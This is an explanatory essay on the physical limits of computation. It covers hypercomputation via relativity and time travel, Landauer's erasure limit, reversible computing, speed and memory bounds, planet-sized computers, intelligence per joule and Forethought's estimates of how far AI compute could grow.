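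Yudkowsky also claimed that some known physical processes are impossible to simulate on an ordinary computer. When Sandberg asked which, Yudkowsky remembered something in a book by the physicist Roger Penrose but couldn't find the details. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) points out that undecidable questions within a physical theory aren't enough to make a process impossible to simulate. Nature would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and nobody has shown that it does.

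### Negative energy and faster-than-light travel

If a computer is dense enough, it collapses into a black hole. Yudkowsky proposed avoiding this with "negative matter", whose mass would cancel that of the ordinary parts, so that any amount of machinery could fit into a given volume. Sandberg replied that if such matter existed, empty space would decay into it, because the decay would release energy. He allowed one exception, the Casimir effect, in which the space between two very close metal plates has slightly less energy than ordinary empty space. Yudkowsky answered by suggesting that the computing be done between two charged plates.

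The plates are uncharged, but the bigger problem is that the effect is tiny. For ideal plates 100 nanometres apart, the negative energy is equivalent to about 5 × 10^-24 kilograms per square metre. Even a carbon plate one atom thick would have over 10^17 times as much mass. Quantum theory also allows negative energy in other situations, but physicists have derived limits on it. In general, the more negative the energy, the shorter the time it can last. Nobody has shown how to collect enough negative energy to cancel the mass of a computer.

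Yudkowsky listed wormholes, tachyons, black holes and several other possible routes to faster-than-light travel, and concluded that the limits on speed "leak like a sieve". Sandberg agreed that some solutions of Einstein's equations let a traveller get anywhere in a finite time by their own clock, but saw no reason to think that any of them describes our universe. Evidence since then hasn't favoured the possibilities on Yudkowsky's list. Nobody has observed a tachyon, a particle that always outruns light. Measuring one of two entangled particles instantly changes what an experimenter should expect of the other, but standard quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to send a message this way. A wormhole that stays open long enough to cross seems to need negative energy. Faster-than-light signals would shorten the delays inside a large computer, but they wouldn't make its parts infinitely fast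 unless they also allowed time travel.

### Halving the time of every step

The system that Bostrom imagined organising all of infinity in two seconds was an accelerating machine, which completes each step in half the time of the one before. Aaronson calculates that its steps would shrink to the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, in fewer than 150 steps. Below that scale the usual notion of time is thought to break down, so the machine would fail after very little computation. Nobody has tested physics at such short times, so this conclusion depends on what physicists expect from a theory of quantum gravity that they don't yet have. But a proponent of the machine has to assume that ordinary time continues below the Planck time, and no experiment supports this either.

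Aaronson also discusses a dialogue by the philosopher Mark Hogarth, in which a character argues that it is unfair to dismiss hypercomputers for not fitting into our universe, since Turing's ideal computer might not fit either. According to one cosmological theory, the universe will collapse in a few billion years, which would interrupt the computer's calculation. Aaronson thinks the comparison fails because theorems about ideal computers usually translate into statements about finite ones. For example, one simple logic problem provably requires a circuit with at least 10^125 components for inputs of size 610. It is unclear whether theorems about hypercomputers have finite counterparts.

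### Slowing down the person who waits

Relativity seems to offer another way to speed up a computation. A user starts a computer on Earth, flies away at nearly the speed of light and returns. Less time passes on the ship than on Earth, so the computer may have worked for a thousand years while the user aged by one.

The obstacle is energy. Making time on a one-tonne ship pass a thousand times more slowly takes about 9 × 10^22 joules, or roughly 150 years of the world's current energy use, not counting the fuel needed to turn around and stop. Slowing time by a further factor of ten takes about ten times the energy.

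Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, find a limit that applies even to a traveller with unlimited fuel. Quantum theory predicts that an accelerating traveller encounters thermal radiation in what would otherwise be empty space, and that faster acceleration makes it hotter. If the traveller can survive temperatures up to T for a time τ on their own clock, the speed-up α satisfies

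ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This rules out an infinite speed-up in a finite time, but the bound is extremely loose. For a traveller who can survive only room temperature, one second would allow a speed-up of e raised to the power of about 10^14. Fuel would run out long before that.

Borsten and Kim also consider a universe in which space closes on itself, so that a traveller can circle it without accelerating and thus avoid the radiation. The Casimir effect, which Yudkowsky had proposed as a loophole, is an obstacle here because the energy and momentum of the vacuum around the traveller grow without limit as the traveller approaches the speed of light.

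Their bound assumes a traveller with a body. They exclude a mind made of pure information, which could travel as a beam of light and experience no time on the way. An AI system might be able to do this, but it could get the same benefit by switching itself off until the answer is ready. Either way, the computer on Earth works no faster, so the method doesn't increase the amount of computation done by a given date.

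### Seeing an infinite computation finish

General relativity permits Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, in which a computer can run forever by its own clock while an observer takes only a finite time by their own clock to reach a point whose past contains the computer's entire infinite history. The observer could then solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if it stops. If no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches that point, the program never stops.

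Etesi and Németi designed a device that uses a rotating black hole, with the computer orbiting outside while the observer falls in. A rotating black hole has both an inner and an outer horizon, and any signal the computer ever sends reaches the observer before or at the inner horizon. (In a black hole that doesn't rotate, the observer hits the singularity before the later signals arrive.) Both the computer and the observer move in free fall, so neither needs enormous acceleration. The observer can also avoid the ring-shaped singularity. Etesi and Németi conclude that general relativity, taken by itself, permits the device, and they set aside the question of what is computable given everything known about our universe.

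Including the rest of physics creates serious problems. Light that falls in over an infinite time reaches the observer in a finite time, so its frequency and energy rise without limit near the inner horizon. The computer could adjust its own signals to compensate, but it can't control the other radiation falling in. Disturbances make the gravitational energy near this horizon grow exponentially, an effect called mass inflation. According to *A note on the stability of the Cauchy horizon* (2024), this growth is enough to destroy the horizon. *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024) finds the effect more robust than people commonly appreciate. It typically develops in about the time light takes to cross the black hole, around a minute for the one at the centre of the Milky Way.

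The computer doesn't have infinite time either, because black holes slowly evaporate. Borsten and Kim consider preventing this by surrounding the black hole with radiation at the same temperature. But the computer would then sit in that radiation forever, and a particle with enough energy to destroy it would eventually arrive. They also argue from a proposed principle of quantum gravity that the observer would burn up at the inner horizon. Some of these arguments rely on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, so the case is strong but not proven. Even an observer who survived could not send the answer out of the black hole, and so could not use it to change anything outside.

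### Computing with time travel

Yudkowsky's main example was the Tipler cylinder, a solution of Einstein's equations in which a massive rotating cylinder creates closed timelike curves. These are paths that take a traveller into their own past without locally exceeding the speed of light. The standard solution requires an infinitely long cylinder, so this route to unlimited computation would itself need an infinite object.

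Sending a computer's answer back in time to the moment it started would not be enough to make computers infinitely fast. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives two reasons. The first is that someone could receive the answer and then change the question, which creates a paradox. The second is that some machine would still have to run for the whole computation, so receiving the answer early doesn't make a computation of 10^1000 years feasible.

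They instead use a model by the physicist David Deutsch, in which whatever enters the loop must match what comes out, at least in its probabilities. Suppose a machine receives a three-digit code from the future and tries it on a lock. If the code works, the machine sends it back in time unchanged. If it fails, the machine adds one (going from 999 to 000) and sends back the result. If exactly one code opens the lock, the only consistent history is one in which the correct code arrives at the start, so the machine finds it after a single try.

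Aaronson and Watrous proved that if the computation in the loop uses only polynomial resources, the machine could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Polynomial resources means that the number of steps and bits grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. Quantum computers with time travel could solve the same class and no more. Neither kind of machine would be a hypercomputer, because an ordinary computer could solve the same problems given enough time.

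The result changes if the loop can carry messages of unlimited length. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) showed that a computer could then solve the halting problem, and any problem an ordinary computer could solve if it were given the answers to halting questions. In the paper's method, the message is a record of the first steps of the program under test. If the record shows the program stopping, the machine sends it back unchanged. If the record is valid but the program is still running, the machine tosses a coin and either adds one more step or starts again with an empty record. If the record contains an error, the machine starts again.

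If the program eventually stops, the only consistent message is the complete record of its run. If it never stops, the consistent messages are unfinished records, with probability 1/2 for no steps, 1/4 for one step, 1/8 for two, and so on. Reading the message once therefore shows whether the program stops. The infinite computing power comes from allowing messages of unlimited length. If a program stops after 10^500 steps, the loop has to carry a record of all of them.

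We don't yet know whether closed timelike curves can exist. Aaronson and colleagues note that creating a new one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy, and that a definitive answer needs a theory of quantum gravity. The computing results also depend on Deutsch's model. Under a rival model that conditions on a consistent outcome, even unlimited loops solve only what ordinary computers can, provided a certain finiteness condition holds. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson suggests that nature might always have an "out". For example, the computer might never turn on, just as a time traveller's gun might jam when they try to shoot their grandfather.

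### Assuming known law and saying so

None of these proposals gives an agent unlimited computation under all known physics. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) argues that agnosticism is still prudent, because someone may invent a more ingenious design. Aaronson thinks the repeated failures are some evidence against unlimited computation. Physicists trust the ban on perpetual motion partly because many clever machines have almost worked and then failed for a subtle reason. The two views are compatible if agnosticism means giving unlimited computation a small probability instead of an even chance.

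Some physicists use limits on computation to judge physical theories. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) argues that a theory combining quantum matter with classical gravity would make certain very hard search problems easy, and treats this as a reason to doubt the theory. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) takes the same approach. Such reasoning may be a good way to look for new physics, but it isn't evidence for the limits because it assumes them.

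Like Naam, most authors who calculate limits assume known physical law, state which laws they use and see what follows. Sandberg (1999) justifies this in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* by noting that physical laws constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". Yudkowsky himself assumed physical limits in a 2025 argument.

A forecaster can then treat new physics as a separate uncertainty. They might calculate the maximum computing speed of a machine of a given mass under known physics, and add a 1% chance that a discovery will make that limit irrelevant before the forecast date. A reader who thinks 1% is too low can change it without redoing the calculation.

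## Limits on a computer of given mass, energy and size

A computer's mass fixes its energy, which limits how fast it can change state. Its energy and size together limit how much information it can store, and its surface area limits how fast it can get rid of the heat it produces. Known physics gives a number for each limit, though some of these numbers are much more certain than others.

### The heat from erasing a bit

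In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit, which means setting the bit to 0 whatever its value was before. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the argument starts from the fact that the basic laws of motion are one-to-one. Two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state, so erasure can't destroy the difference between a stored 0 and a stored 1. If the difference moves to another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules and raises their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. The increase is at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At temperature T, this requires an amount of heat

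Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A data centre drawing one gigawatt at that temperature could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, the minimum energy per bit is a hundred times lower.

Experiments agree with the formula. In 2012 a group at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon stored a bit in the position of a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average levelled off at kT ln 2. Other groups have since come close to the limit with magnetic bits. The limit applies to averages, so a single erasure can release less heat by chance,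 but a machine that beat the limit on average would break the second law of thermodynamics.

Today's chips use many orders of magnitude more energy per bit erased than Landauer's limit requires, but the limit would matter for very dense and fast machines. Sandberg describes a hypothetical molecular computer that holds 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre and switches each one 10^15 times a second. If every switch erased a bit at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would produce 2.8 million watts of heat and vaporise.

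### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument that an operation must release kT ln 2 of heat covers only operations that lose information. The mathematician John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this much. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, but AND loses some because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs produce a 0.

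A designer can replace AND with the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Lloyd notes that Toffoli gates alone can compute any logical function.

A computer built this way fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would release the heat it had avoided. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. His computer runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the program backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. Sandberg reports that a reversible version of a program takes time proportional to the original's running time and needs somewhat more memory.

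Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum energy per operation, but a reversible computer still has to erase some bits:

- Heat or a cosmic ray occasionally flips a bit by accident. Several wrong states have to become one right state, so correcting the error is an erasure and costs at least kT ln 2.
- New memory has to start blank, and blanking a bit of unknown value is also an erasure.
- An agent that keeps observing an unpredictable world fills its memory with records. It can't run the world backwards to remove them, so it eventually has to erase some.

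A designer can make thermal errors rare by raising the energy barrier between a stored 0 and a stored 1. The probability of an error is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A chemical bond provides a barrier of about 10^-19 joules, which makes this factor about 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. Doubling the barrier lowers it to about 10^-21. In an ideal reversible computer, a higher barrier doesn't produce more heat, because the machine recovers the energy it uses to cross it. However, the heat from a reversible operation approaches zero only as the operation becomes very slow, so reducing heat means reducing speed.

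By 1999, when Lloyd wrote his paper, engineers had already built reversible circuits that gave off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovers part of the energy its circuits use. Such chips are still prototypes, and they give off far more heat than kT ln 2 per operation.

### Energy and speed

A computer works by moving from one state to another. Two quantum states are "orthogonal" if a measurement can always tell them apart. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin calculated how soon a system with a given average energy can reach a state orthogonal to its current one.

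A quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy. Let p_n be the share of the component with energy E_n, counting from the lowest energy the system can have. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

The overlap starts at 1, and the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when it reaches 0. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component gives

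Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where E is the average energy, h is Planck's constant, and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is 0, both parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. The change therefore takes at least

t = h/4E.

A system can flip back and forth between two states at this rate, 4E/h times a second. If it has to pass through a long sequence of states without repeating any, the maximum is half as high, 2E/h. Under this lower limit, adding one joule to a computer raises its maximum rate by about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

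An earlier theorem limited the rate by the spread of a system's energy instead of its average, which left open the possibility that a system with little energy on average but a huge spread could change arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) then showed that the bound combining the average and the spread is tight, so no stronger bound is possible using only those two quantities. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't increase the total rate of operations, because if a thousand logic gates share the energy, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

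Hans Bremermann (1962), in *Self-Organizing Systems 1962*, conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. The earlier estimate of 10^93 bits for an Earth-sized computer relies on this figure. Bremermann took mc²/h as the highest frequency that a mass m can support, and treated it as the bandwidth of a communication channel. With the exact constants, this gives 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), other researchers have largely disputed his use of the uncertainty principle. Even so, mc²/h is exactly a quarter of the 4E/h that Margolus and Levitin's theorem gives for the same mass.

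The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state. A computer doesn't need to do that at every step, so the theorem doesn't prove that a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer with an internal clock that tracks which step comes next. The clock's reading is a wave spread over about as many steps as the whole program has, and the computation advances as the wave moves. The steps happen in the right order, although nobody could say exactly when each one happens. However long the program is, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, so its speed relative to its energy can grow without limit. In Jordan's worked example, someone who reads the result at the right time has at least an 88% chance of finding the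 computation finished.

Jordan's clock needs another quantum bit for every step, so a longer program needs a bigger machine. He concludes that a limit on speed requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. The limit of 4E/h may also be too high. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that merely runs through distinguishable states. The formula is therefore a good guide to the order of magnitude, but it is less firmly established than Landauer's limit.

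### Energy, size and memory

A memory that can be in N distinguishable states holds log₂ N bits, so a limit on memory is a limit on the number of states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found one by thinking about black holes. Suppose someone drops a box into a black hole. The entropy of the box disappears from view, and the hole's own entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy and size of the box. If the box could contain unlimited entropy, the total would fall, which the second law forbids. The Bekenstein bound for a region of radius R and energy E is

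I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2),

where I is the number of bits, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. This comes to 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound allows it 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The bound is very loose for ordinary objects. Sandberg calculates that it allows a hydrogen atom about four million bits. Only black holes reach it, and a black hole with a radius of 6.2 centimetres has about seven times the mass of the Earth.

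For a much lower figure, Lloyd counts the states that a kilogram of energy in a litre could actually take. Most of them are disordered, and a simple model treats them as hot radiation:

1. A mass of one kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), about the energy of a 20-megatonne bomb.
2. The energy of radiation in a fixed volume grows with the fourth power of its temperature. To contain this much energy, a litre of radiation has to be at 5.9 × 10^8 K.
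3. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which gives 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
4. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

This result is almost eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein bound. The calculation leaves out some kinds of particle, and others may be undiscovered, but even ten thousand times as many kinds would raise the result only tenfold.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

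Lloyd applies these limits to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Using the faster rate, 4E/h, he calculates that it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second and store about 10^31 bits. Each bit can flip about 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre machine, and in that time each bit flips about ten billion times. Because signals take so much longer to cross the machine than a bit takes to flip, the laptop has to run a huge number of operations in parallel.

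A computer can reach these figures only by turning all of its matter into energy. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. Lloyd compares the memory of his machine to a thermonuclear explosion. It would be a plasma at close to a billion degrees, which no known container could hold. He also assumes that someone can control the exact state of every particle in the plasma. Designers of quantum computers choose low temperatures and energies because this control is difficult.

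Cooling the machine would be just as hard. Even if its logic is perfectly reversible, it has to correct its errors and send the erased bits out as radiation. Lloyd estimates that its surface could radiate them fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, would have to flow through the machine, replacing its entire energy content in less than a nanosecond.

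Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would solve the delay problem, because a signal could travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip. The machine would run at the same speed but hold only 4 × 10^16 bits of memory, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Whether anyone could read the answer from its radiation is an open question in quantum gravity.

A kilogram of ordinary matter is a more useful case. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored single bits on individual nuclei. The electrical forces between particles allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, and faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10^40 operations per second, which happens to be the budget Christiano used in his argument that a best program exists.

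Unlike in an ordinary computer, almost every operation in this machine would have to be reversible. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, more than a million times humanity's current power use. Getting data in and out would also be slow. Lloyd calculates that reading and rewriting 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years. Physics doesn't forbid such a computer, but nobody knows how to build one, so a forecaster should treat 10^40 operations per second as an upper limit for solid matter and not as a prediction.

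### How large a solid computer can be

A designer who wants more computing power can also use more mass. Sandberg calculated how big a solid computer could be before its own gravity crushed it. He chose diamond, because its bonds are among the strongest in chemistry. Breaking one takes about 6 × 10^-19 joules, and neighbouring atoms are 1.54 × 10^-10 metres apart. Dividing the energy by the cube of the distance gives the pressure at which the crystal collapses, about 1.6 × 10^11 newtons per square metre. The pressure at the centre of a sphere with constant density ρ and radius R is

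P = 2πGρ²R²/3,

where G is the gravitational constant. With the density of diamond, the centre reaches the critical pressure at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the radius of the Earth. The sphere would have a little over twice the Earth's mass.

This is an engineering limit for solid bodies held up by chemical bonds. A sphere with half the density could have twice the radius and four times the mass. Sandberg also describes ways to support larger structures, such as rotation or streams of fast-moving magnetic pellets. But signals take longer to cross a larger structure.

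Light takes 65 milliseconds to cross the largest diamond sphere. In that time, a switch that acts once per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) would act about 6.5 × 10^10 times. A neuron takes about a millisecond per step, and a signal crosses a human brain in about the same time. If the whole machine ran slowly enough for its switches to match a neuron's pace, a signal would take two years to cross it.

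A large, fast mind therefore has to consist of many loosely connected parts. With picosecond switches, a signal can cross a part within one step only if the part is at most 0.3 millimetres across. Sandberg suggests organising such parts in levels, where the smallest would do most of the processing on their own and larger groups would coordinate them more slowly. The human brain works a little like this, since its low-level systems handle much of perception and movement before a person is conscious of them. A mind that thought at human speed could be much larger, up to about 30,000 kilometres across, before delays slowed it down.

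How much the delay matters depends on the task. A planet-sized computer could check billions of independent designs at once and lose almost no time to the delay. But if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, distant parts can't help, and a small machine will finish just as soon. Adding mass therefore increases the total computation a machine can do in a day much more reliably than it speeds up a single sequence of dependent steps.

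Unlike the delay, the energy needed to send a message may be avoidable. Landauer (1996) argued in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* that no minimum energy per bit applies to every method of communication. He argued that the minimum engineers often assume, kT ln 2 per bit, does hold for ordinary electromagnetic transmission. He didn't offer the alternative methods he described as practical designs.

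### Size, speed and cooling

Large machines also have trouble losing heat, because the heat grows with volume and the surface grows more slowly. Suppose a ball of radius R produces P watts in each cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface. Setting the heat it produces equal to the heat it radiates gives a maximum radius of

R = 3σT⁴/P,

where T is the highest temperature the machine can survive and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. At 1,000 K, a machine that produces one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of 170 kilometres. A human brain produces roughly 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A ball that produced heat as densely would reach 1,000 K at a radius of only 12 metres.

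A designer can relax this limit by pumping coolant out to large radiators, or by spreading the computer out so that it has more surface. Both take up space, and signals take longer to cross a computer that is more spread out. Running the computer hotter also relaxes the limit. The power that a surface radiates grows as T⁴ and the energy needed to erase a bit grows as T, so the number of bits the computer can erase per second grows as T³. But heat also causes errors, and correcting them requires more erasures.

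Sandberg's design for Zeus, a planet-sized computer, shows how severe the compromise can be. Zeus is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres that runs at 4 K to keep thermal errors rare. Connections take up most of the space, because a machine with more parts needs longer wires between them. All the processors and memory fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres thick. Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations a second, but it could radiate only 10^10 watts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second, so fewer than one operation in 10^16 could erase a bit. At 300 K it could erase about 600,000 times as many bits, but it would need nearly three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

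No single design is best at everything. A small, dense computer has short delays, but it is hard to cool and has less memory. A cold, reversible computer can be enormous, but it can erase very little data and correct few errors. A forecast that combines the maximum speed of one design with the memory of another and the cooling of a third describes a machine that nobody could build.

### Intelligence per joule

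These limits apply to operations, bits and heat. Deriving limits on intelligence from them would require knowing how much computation a given level of intelligence needs.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss once argued that electronic computers were unlikely to rival the human mind soon, because with the technology of the time, a computer with the mind's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for a brain. He estimated that closing the gap would take about 120 years. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a post on Sandberg's blog, replies that assuming some number of operations per second for the brain "will give you any answer you want". Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most estimates. It also now looks too high because computers match people at many kinds of intellectual work, even though the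 whole world generates less than 10 terawatts of electricity.

The same post tries to estimate how close the brain is to Landauer's limit, but its value for the limit at body temperature is less than half the correct one. With the right value, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, or about 8 million for each synapse, the connection between two neurons. Simulating the electrical currents at one synapse in detail takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be within a factor of ten of the limit. But a simpler model of the neuron needs only about a hundredth as many operations. In one mathematical model of a neural network, a neuron loses about one bit each time it fires, which would be 10^11 bits per second for the whole brain. By that count, the brain uses almost 100 billion times as much energy as Landauer's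 limit requires. Any estimate of the brain's efficiency therefore depends on which of its physical events are counted as part of its thinking.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what an agent achieves. Its two measures are the number of bits an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule and the number of bits of control it has per joule. An agent that can reliably steer the world into any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

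Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on learning. An agent can't learn more about its environment than it takes in from its data, and under certain assumptions about the physics of the learner, each bit it takes in produces at least k ln 2 of entropy. If the agent also reuses its memory and returns to the same overall condition after each round, that entropy has to leave as at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. An agent at room temperature can then learn at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat. For control, they offer a similar number only as a plausible yardstick.

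The limit on bits per joule holds only if the agent reuses its memory. An agent given blank memory can copy any number of facts into it with a reversible operation and release almost no heat, so the number of bits per joule has no upper limit. This calculation leaves out the energy that someone else spent blanking the memory.

The measures also depend on the choice of test. In one example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models of different sizes by counting how many fewer bits the larger one needs to encode a billion tokens, or pieces of text. They find that training the larger model gained about 0.1 bits per extra joule. With two billion tokens, the same two models would have given about 0.2 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers are comparable only if everyone uses the same conventions.

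Neither measure captures intelligence in the sense of an agent's ability to achieve its goals. An agent can learn a lot about its surroundings and still choose badly. The control measure depends on what the agent's body could do under the best possible choices, so a good pilot and a bad one get the same score in the same aircraft.

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed physical work an agent brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This work can include large effects set off by a small action, which makes it hard to separate intelligence from resources. If two engineers make the same decision to open the gates of a dam, the one with the bigger reservoir releases more energy and gets a higher score. The framework, which also includes a speculative account of gravity, is not an established theory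 of intelligence.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) ask whether a system that improves itself could become infinitely capable in a finite time. They use limits on power, memory and communication to cap its rate of improvement. This cap can rule out infinite capability in their model, but it doesn't determine how intelligent a system with a given power supply can become, because a better algorithm may achieve more with the same number of operations.

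That is the main obstacle to any limit on intelligence per joule. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items almost instantly, while a person might need an hour, because the human brain uses a slow, general method for a simple task. The brain's 20 watts are therefore not a minimum for other designs. To derive a minimum, someone would have to prove that every method for a task erases at least a certain number of bits. Nobody has done this for human-level reasoning, and reversible computing might make the minimum very small.

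## How much computation could ever be had

We can estimate how much energy anyone could ever collect and how much computation it would allow, though nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of energy can support. The estimates start with the chips of 2025 and end with the energy of distant galaxies.

### From today's chips to the Sun

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough note by a research organisation on how far effective compute could rise above its level of March 2025. It considers three ways to raise it:

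- Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude.
- Better chips could add about 2 with conventional technology, and about 6 if they approach Landauer's limit.
- More chips could add about 5 if they run on energy captured on Earth, and about 14 if they use everything the Sun emits.

Software alone therefore gives 12 orders of magnitude, and software and better chips together give 18. Adding more chips brings the total to 23 using Earth's energy or 32 using the Sun's. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years, so the current pace can't last much longer than a few decades. Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

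The figure for chips comes from a short calculation:

1. At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10.
3. Dividing gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

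Landauer's limit is a physical law, but the figure of 10 erasures per FLOP is a guess. A conventional circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers with a few hundred logic gates, most of which lose information, so reaching 10 erasures would take partly reversible logic. At 300 erasures per FLOP, the room for improvement shrinks from 6.5 to 5 orders of magnitude. Fully reversible chips could improve by more than 6.5. Cooling the chips wouldn't help on Earth, because a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chips save.

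The figure of 2 orders of magnitude for conventional chips is an engineering limit. Forethought takes it from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, which estimates that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient.

To estimate how many chips there could be, Forethought starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1% to 0.3%. It assumes this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture 3,000-fold. The second assumption is generous, because humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of energy in all forms, and 3,000 times that would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

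The estimate for the whole Sun, on the other hand, looks too low. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and AI chips drew at most about 10 gigawatts in early 2025, so the gap is over 16 orders of magnitude rather than the estimated 14. The difference comes partly from rounding down and partly from the starting point, because electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. A computer that used all this power and radiated its heat from the outside of a sphere at room temperature would need a sphere so large that light would take almost half an hour to cross it.

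### The guess about software

The software figure rests on a comparison with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, or roughly 10^15 per second for thirty years. Forethought assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6, then a future model, would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which meant that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, a difference of 5 orders of magnitude.

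The brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and their brains evolved under biological constraints. Forethought cites an estimate that removing these handicaps would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

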